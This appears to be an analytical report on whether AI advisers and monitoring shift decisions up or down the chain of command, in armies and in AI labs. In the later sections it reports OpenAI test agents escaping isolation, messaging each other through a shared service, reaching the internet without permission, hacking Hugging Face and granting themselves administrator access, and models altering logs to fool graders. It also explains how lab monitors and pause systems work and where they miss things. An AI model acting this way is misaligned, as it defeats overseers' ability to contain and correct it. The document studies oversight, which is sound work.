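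A shared AI adviser can raise the average quality of decisions and still make disasters more likely. Suppose the enemy sets out dummy tanks, and each of ten captains has an 80 percent chance of spotting the trick. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are fooled is about one in ten million. Now suppose they all follow an AI that spots the trick 90 percent of the time. Each captain is less likely to be fooled, but the chance that all ten are fooled rises to one in ten.

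Maven came close to Lipsky's case because Anthropic was its only supplier of language models when the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on how the models could be used. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and a senior official complained that the department had been "single-threaded" on one supplier. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks, but considers it unclear which models, if any, will become available in Maven. More suppliers would help with Lipsky's problem only if different units used different models or compared the models' answers.

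Lipsky would limit AI to simple, high-volume tasks and have officers learn to plan without it before they use it. He also wants field exercises in which the Army gives leaders a faulty model and grades them on whether they notice. Between the world wars, George Marshall similarly sent infantry students into the field with bad maps.

Antonio Salinas and David Gioe, in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), fear that shared advice will also be cautious. They argue that software would have advised against the Athenian charge at Marathon, the Union bayonet charge at Little Round Top and the Normandy landings. Nobody has tested this claim, and Normandy is a poor example because better information made Eisenhower's gamble reasonable. The Allies had weather data from the Atlantic that showed a 36-hour break in the storm. The Germans lacked that data and thought an invasion was impossible.

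Salinas and Gioe partly accept this. They write that AI might encourage boldness by giving commanders a clearer view of the enemy's weaknesses, and that people remember gambles like Normandy more fondly than failures like Gallipoli. Their more convincing point is that a commander who overrides the software and fails will have a hard time defending himself, so he may go along with it to protect his career, even when he has good reason not to. Perez's squad leader had much the same reason for asking headquarters for confirmation. A captain in that position may rarely use her formal authority to do anything the software didn't suggest.

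### War games and eye trackers

Officers at the US Army War College have deferred to AI in this way. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game on July 18, 2025, in which a team of staff officers used Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The instructors discouraged the team from using it at first. When the instructors allowed it, the players immediately asked for a plan, and the AI gave them one that ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into play, they realized the plan couldn't work, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

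In an exercise earlier that month, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such models can't reason about situations without precedent goes too far, because the students missed Taiwan too and nothing in the scenario mentioned it. The exercise does show that an AI may fail to point out something its users have also missed.

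Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential." GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably catch many such errors. But better models won't necessarily make people less deferential, because people find it harder to doubt an adviser that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

A controlled experiment gives some support to the idea that software can relieve an overloaded commander. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most with military training, protect a simulated convoy. Each student supervised three simulated drone operators on several large screens, and the experimenters twice called the student away for another task. Each student completed two sessions, both with an eye tracker. In one session, a message or flashing box appeared on the map screen if the student missed an important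 change, such as the loss of a drone, for three seconds. These cues followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

Students scored higher with the cues (*p* = .013) on a scale that gave half the weight to the convoy's condition and the rest to speed and to reporting late strikes. But those who had the cues in their first session scored about the same in both sessions. Practice could explain this even if the cues helped both groups. If practice and the cues each added ten points, students who got the cues second would gain 20 points, while students who got them first would gain ten from practice and lose ten when the cues were removed. The result is also consistent with the cues helping only people who already know the task.

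The cues didn't significantly speed up students' first decisions after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .631). Jei and colleagues didn't test whether the cues made students interfere more with their operators.

Most of the students (88 percent) never noticed the software's cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a good sign because people often find alerts annoying. But if the software points to the wrong thing, a commander can't question guidance he doesn't know he is getting, though the students could still see the whole map.

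### What a summary leaves out

A commander who reads a machine-generated summary sees only the information the software included. The Air Force officer with the three-inch folder at least knew that he had only skimmed it. If software had reduced the folder to one page, he could have read every word and felt fully informed, with less reason to think about the data he had missed.

A clear summary could raise a leader's confidence more than his accuracy, as video did for the overconfident colonel. It also removes a warning sign, because a general who gets more reports than he can read knows that he can't keep up and may delegate for that reason.

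Omissions compound when several levels of command summarize in turn. If a battalion's software passes on a tenth of what it receives, and the brigade's and division's do the same, 1 observation in 1,000 reaches the corps. It will often fit the general pattern, because a summary is supposed to give the main picture. A lone report that a convoy is carrying children is easy to lose.

Human staffs leave things out too. Officers soften bad news, and Ukrainian officers have hidden lost positions from their superiors. Software has no career motive to do this, but it may be summarizing reports by people who do. If a commander asks why something was left out, a staff officer may remember the reason, while a language model may give an explanation that isn't the real one.

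INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Elise Annett and James Giordano, argues that advantage in war increasingly comes from control over the "decision environment." According to a 2026 Small Wars Journal summary of the same title, they say AI systems help determine which data count as "viable and valuable" before a commander sees anything. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will stop double-checking because they assume the system already has.

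Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, is more hopeful and expects staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. That would be an improvement on Cukor's 3 percent. But officers also discovered contradictions between reports by assembling them by hand.

AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, extend this problem. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to have agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) points out that agents may choose which sources to consult. A commander could then lack information because the agent never looked for it. The paper also warns that putting a person in charge of such a system doesn't guarantee real oversight.

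A staff could reduce the danger by checking the reports the software discards. If 5 percent of them matter, an officer who reads 20 at random each day has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that does. Reading them takes perhaps an hour and would soon show whether the summaries were leaving out too much. Random checks wouldn't reliably catch a single vital report, so the software should also forward every report of certain kinds, such as warnings about a hospital.

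### Counting who decides

None of this evidence measures whether AI moves decisions up or down the chain of command. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 concerns staff size, the War College observed how teams used advice, and Jei and colleagues scored commanders working alone. To show a shift, researchers would need records of which echelon made each kind of decision before and after a force adopted AI. The U.S. Army still lists the effect of AI on subordinates' initiative among its open research questions.

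The software could make such a study fairly easy. Because Maven handles strike requests digitally, it could record who approved each one, how long the answer took and whether the subordinate had needed to ask. An army that introduced the system in some brigades a year before others could compare the two groups over that year. It would also need to record how often captains departed from the AI's recommendation. If captains still made the decisions but nearly always chose the top-ranked option, a count of approvals would not show the change that worries Lipsky.

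## Who would decide in an AI crisis

AI companies have tools for watching their own models, much as Maven lets officers watch a battlefield. The critics' fifth premise is that these tools would shift decisions to senior leaders when a model becomes dangerous. In an AI crisis, a model is causing or may soon cause serious harm, and people have to act before they know exactly what is happening. An engineer might cut off a group of agents from the network or stop a training run. A company might suspend a model that millions of people use. Somebody also has to decide whether to warn a government. The disruption varies greatly, since few outsiders notice a stopped experiment, while suspending a public model interrupts every customer's work.

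### Powers to decide and duties to inform

OpenAI places decisions about releasing a model near the top of the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, approve or reject them. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that this committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

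Staff far below the executive level can stop a research run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end the experiment sooner, and OpenAI doesn't mention any need for executive approval.

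The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reports that it replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead." The change moved the decision whether to pause from a written rule to the company's leaders, and the stated reason was competition rather than better information about the models.

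Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. A harsh review can embarrass the company, but it doesn't give the reviewer the power to stop a training run.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also require companies to inform authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these requirements. Its staff investigate an incident, determine whether the law requires a report, and send their findings to the authorities by the deadline. A report may prompt an authority to use its other powers, but the duty to report doesn't itself let anyone outside the company stop a model. The same is true of OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a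 voluntary scheme from September 2026 that began with six reports of worrying behavior. Some US lawmakers want to go further with an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test measured hacking ability, and the agents searched online for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Fortune (2026) reports that they hacked four other services.

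OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw one agent leaving messages for others in a shared software service and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning of the internal network. The staff on call traced the scanning to agents in the hacking test, found that they were using the service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

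On July 4, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. Security staff removed exposed credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, and by July 11 they were breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

The OpenAI case was nearly the opposite of Takur Ghar, where a distant commander took control from an officer who knew more. At OpenAI, the people on call kept the decision and got it wrong, and the leaders above them had too little information. One likely reason for the mistake on June 27 is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert looked normal to people who knew the purpose of the run. Critics of up-creep usually consider such familiarity with an operation an advantage.

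After another alert on July 19, staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. Executives began receiving regular reports. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of involving that family of models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's public accounts don't name who made each of these decisions, though a company-wide pause very likely involved its leaders.

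OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The technical report calls this "centralizing" incident response, much of which means handling safety, security and alignment problems through one process, so that an observation like the one in May reaches the people handling an outage in July. Information would move up the organization, but the person on call could still pause a run.

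### Two models held back from above

The clearest cases of decisions made at the top in 2026 had little to do with live monitoring. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. One of them, Fable 5, was offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware, until Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. The filter suggests that officials were worried about what users could do with the model, which they could have learned from tests without watching anyone use it.

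Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The company held the model back voluntarily. Under its framework, the company's leaders already decided on releases, so this decision did not move to a higher level.

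The Commerce Department used its legal authority over exports to take a decision away from a company. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officials stepped in because they could watch the model in real time. If decisions about AI move to higher authorities, the cause may often be law, competition or public alarm, and in those cases removing the live dashboards would change little.

Monitoring had a somewhat larger role in OpenAI's slowdown in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, which an alert had helped uncover, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. But the alert had come weeks before the slowdown, and nobody was watching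 the models in real time and deciding minute by minute.

### How far the comparison with armies goes

The prediction that monitoring will centralize decisions about AI rests on an analogy with armies, and very little direct evidence supports it. No published exercise seems to have given some AI executives a live view of a model and others none. The Hugging Face incident tests parts of the analogy, but it is one incident at one company, and the fullest account comes from the company itself.

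Unlike a drone feed, which shows a general what his own people are doing, AI monitoring shows what a machine is doing. An executive using it might bypass the engineer responsible for that machine. The engineer usually depends on logs too, so she has less of an advantage over the executive than a captain on the scene has over a general. But she does know how the experiment is supposed to run and which odd results are harmless.

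An engineer can also pause a run while she asks for advice and lose mainly time, whereas a captain can't pause a firefight. This weakens the case for letting a subordinate continue an action and strengthens the case for letting her stop one.

Generals are tempted to intervene partly because they used to do the captain's job. A chief executive who can't read a network log may be less tempted, but will still have to answer for a disaster. OpenAI has now built a central system that would make intervening easy. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output and can stop any of them. Only a record of who ordered each pause could show whether executives use it to bypass their engineers.

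Overload should be less severe than it was for generals, because software does most of the reading. At OpenAI, simple detectors check every fragment of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff see only what remains after this filtering, which saves time, but as with any machine summary, they may miss what the software leaves out. Requests would still pile up if an executive insisted on approving every pause.

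Engineers could lose their initiative much as Perez's squad leader did. If stopping a run brings awkward questions and leaving it alone brings none, they will ask permission before stopping it. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the person who wants to keep a suspicious run going needs a good argument instead. The rule will work only if managers don't complain about every pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

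### What a monitoring screen leaves out

The premise about misleading views applies to AI at least as well as to war. Before the incident, OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It covered many of the largest training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the hacking tests, which included the dangerous run. An executive who saw no warnings on a screen could have wrongly concluded that all was well.

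OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect new types of behavior, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make them better at catching this type.

Models may also interfere with what their overseers see. Some OpenAI models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the software that graded them. OpenAI found that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors read, and it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The fighters in the Shah-i-Kot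 valley had no comparable way to gain access to the Predator, though they could hide from it.

A model can also behave differently because it suspects that someone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Similarly, a squad's conduct under a drone gives a general only limited evidence of how it behaves when unobserved.

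The institute had expected something like this. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assessed how well people would be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterward, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organizations. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes several ways oversight could get worse. If it does, executives would have less reliable information about the models as the models became more dangerous.

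### When the duty engineer should pause

Suppose the engineer on duty at night gets an alert that has a 2 percent chance of being real. If it is real, an hour's delay would allow $100 million of harm. Pausing the run for an hour would cost $1 million in idle computers and lost work. (These figures are invented.) Her manager would know whether the alert is real but can't be reached for an hour.

If she waits, the expected harm is 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million. If she pauses, there is a 98 percent chance that she has wasted $1 million, which gives an expected loss of $0.98 million. She should pause at once and keep trying to reach her manager. In general, pausing is better when

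chance the alert is real × harm from delay > chance it is false × cost of a pause

With these losses, the break-even chance is 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. The table shows how it changes with the numbers.

| Chance the alert is real | Harm from an hour's delay | Cost of an hour's pause | Expected harm from waiting | Expected loss from a needless pause | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
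| 2% | $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0.98 million | Pause |
| 0.5% | $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.995 million | Keep running |
| 2% | $10 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.98 million | Keep running |
| 2% | $100 million | $5 million | $2 million | $4.9 million | Keep running |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | $1 million | $5 million | $0.995 million | Pause |

A faster answer from the manager doesn't necessarily change the decision. If the harm and the cost of pausing both build up steadily, a ten-minute wait cuts each to a sixth, and pausing is still cheaper. But stopping and restarting may have a fixed cost, however short the pause. If that fixed cost is half of the $1 million, asking first is cheaper only if the manager can settle the question within about 19 minutes.

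By this arithmetic, OpenAI's 30-minute allowance looks too long. With steady costs, checking for half an hour while the run continues has an expected harm of $1 million, compared with $0.49 million for pausing during the check. OpenAI's staff are paged about probable breaches of critical boundaries, so the alerts should be real more than 2 percent of the time, which further favors an immediate pause. The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, so an hour could pass before anyone has to stop the run.

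Pausing will usually look like a mistake, even when it is the correct decision. If the engineer pauses for 50 such alerts, about 49 of the pauses will be needless and will cost $49 million in total, while the other will prevent $100 million of harm. A manager who judges her by whether each alert was real will think she panics, and her successor will learn to wait before pausing.

Nobody can know these numbers precisely. A company can estimate the chance that an alert is real from past alerts of the same kind, but it has few past disasters to help it estimate the harm. An engineer who has just woken up would struggle to estimate them, so it makes sense for the company to work out in advance which alerts justify a pause.

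### Pauses nobody has to order

Once a company has made that list, software can act on it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's monitors can either raise an alarm or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. To pause a job, a monitor sends its identification number to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for model output. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system stores permissions briefly before checking them again.

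*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI's training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also wants to end tests automatically when the people it pages don't respond quickly. This would reverse command by negation, in which an action goes ahead unless a superior objects. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human involvement.

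With an automatic pause, senior people can choose the rule before a crisis, when they have time to think and hear objections. Neither they nor the engineer has to decide anything during the crisis, so the pause is not clearly a case of deciding at the top or at the bottom.

But a rule covers only the cases its writers foresaw. If OpenAI had exempted hacking tests from a rule about network scans, which would have seemed reasonable in June, the rule would not have applied to the alert of June 27. A central off switch can also fail. OpenAI designed Control Room to refuse all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. A fault could therefore halt all of the company's most advanced research at once, which is tolerable for experiments.

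An interruption would be much less tolerable for a model that hospitals or security teams depend on than for one being tested. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs of the attack against it with Fable 5 and another Anthropic model. Automatic safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Suspending a public model cuts off users like these along with everyone else, so that decision needs a higher threshold than pausing a test, and probably a more senior person to make it.

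### Who should restart a run

The decision to restart an AI system is better suited to senior leaders than the decision to pause it. A pause stops the harm from growing, which gives people time to consult. Restarting too early brings the danger back, and the person who ordered the pause may not know everything that went wrong.

OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, after staff had fixed the weaknesses they had found in the software service. Those staff didn't know what another team had seen in May, and the agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day. Someone in a position to hear from both teams might have kept the tests paused, and that person needn't have been an executive.

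A wider review also costs money. Suppose the engineers have fixed one fault and think there is a 5 percent chance that they have missed another, which would cost $100 million. A three-hour review with other teams would cost $3 million in lost work and cut that chance to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected loss by $4 million, so the review is worth doing. If the engineers were already 98 percent sure that they had missed nothing, the same review would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million, so they should restart without it.

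In August, OpenAI was deciding job by job what could safely resume, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments. But its leaders have a strong commercial interest in restarting the paused jobs, and the company wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays." The board committee can delay a release, but a research run isn't a release, so the committee may not be able to use this power to keep a dangerous experiment switched off.

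### The case for deciding at the top

AI incidents can spread across many places, and an engineer watching a single run can't see all of them. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tests but used the message board to share discoveries and continue one another's work. On July 19, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to give themselves administrator access. Someone overseeing all the runs would have an advantage over an engineer watching one, much as a senior officer who can compare several brigades has an advantage over the commander of one, so Lamb's defense of close oversight has some force here.

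Some harm is also irreversible. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't retrieve private code that an intruder has copied. This makes delay more dangerous, which is a reason to let many people, including junior staff, stop things quickly. The risk of irreversible harm supports central control mainly over decisions to go ahead, such as releasing a model or restarting a run, which a company could reserve for very few people.

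The damage may also fall on outsiders. If the engineer's company would bear only $10 million of the $100 million in harm, with the rest falling on people like Hugging Face's users, its expected cost of waiting would be $0.2 million. That is less than the $0.98 million expected loss from pausing, so the company would do better to let the run continue. Pausing would still be right when everyone's losses are counted. Moving the decision from the engineer to the chief executive wouldn't help, because they work for the same company. This is an argument for giving some authority to a government, or for making companies pay for all the harm they cause.

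A government can also monitor incidents across companies. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A government can order every company to slow down, which would address the objection that one company's pause is pointless if its rivals continue.

Governments are badly placed to manage the first hours of an AI crisis. The breach of Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI didn't link its agents to it until July 20. An official who relied on the company's reports would have heard about the breach at least a week after it ended. To affect a breach that fast, the government would have had to act beforehand, for instance by requiring monitors on every hacking test and a pause whenever a model reaches the internet.
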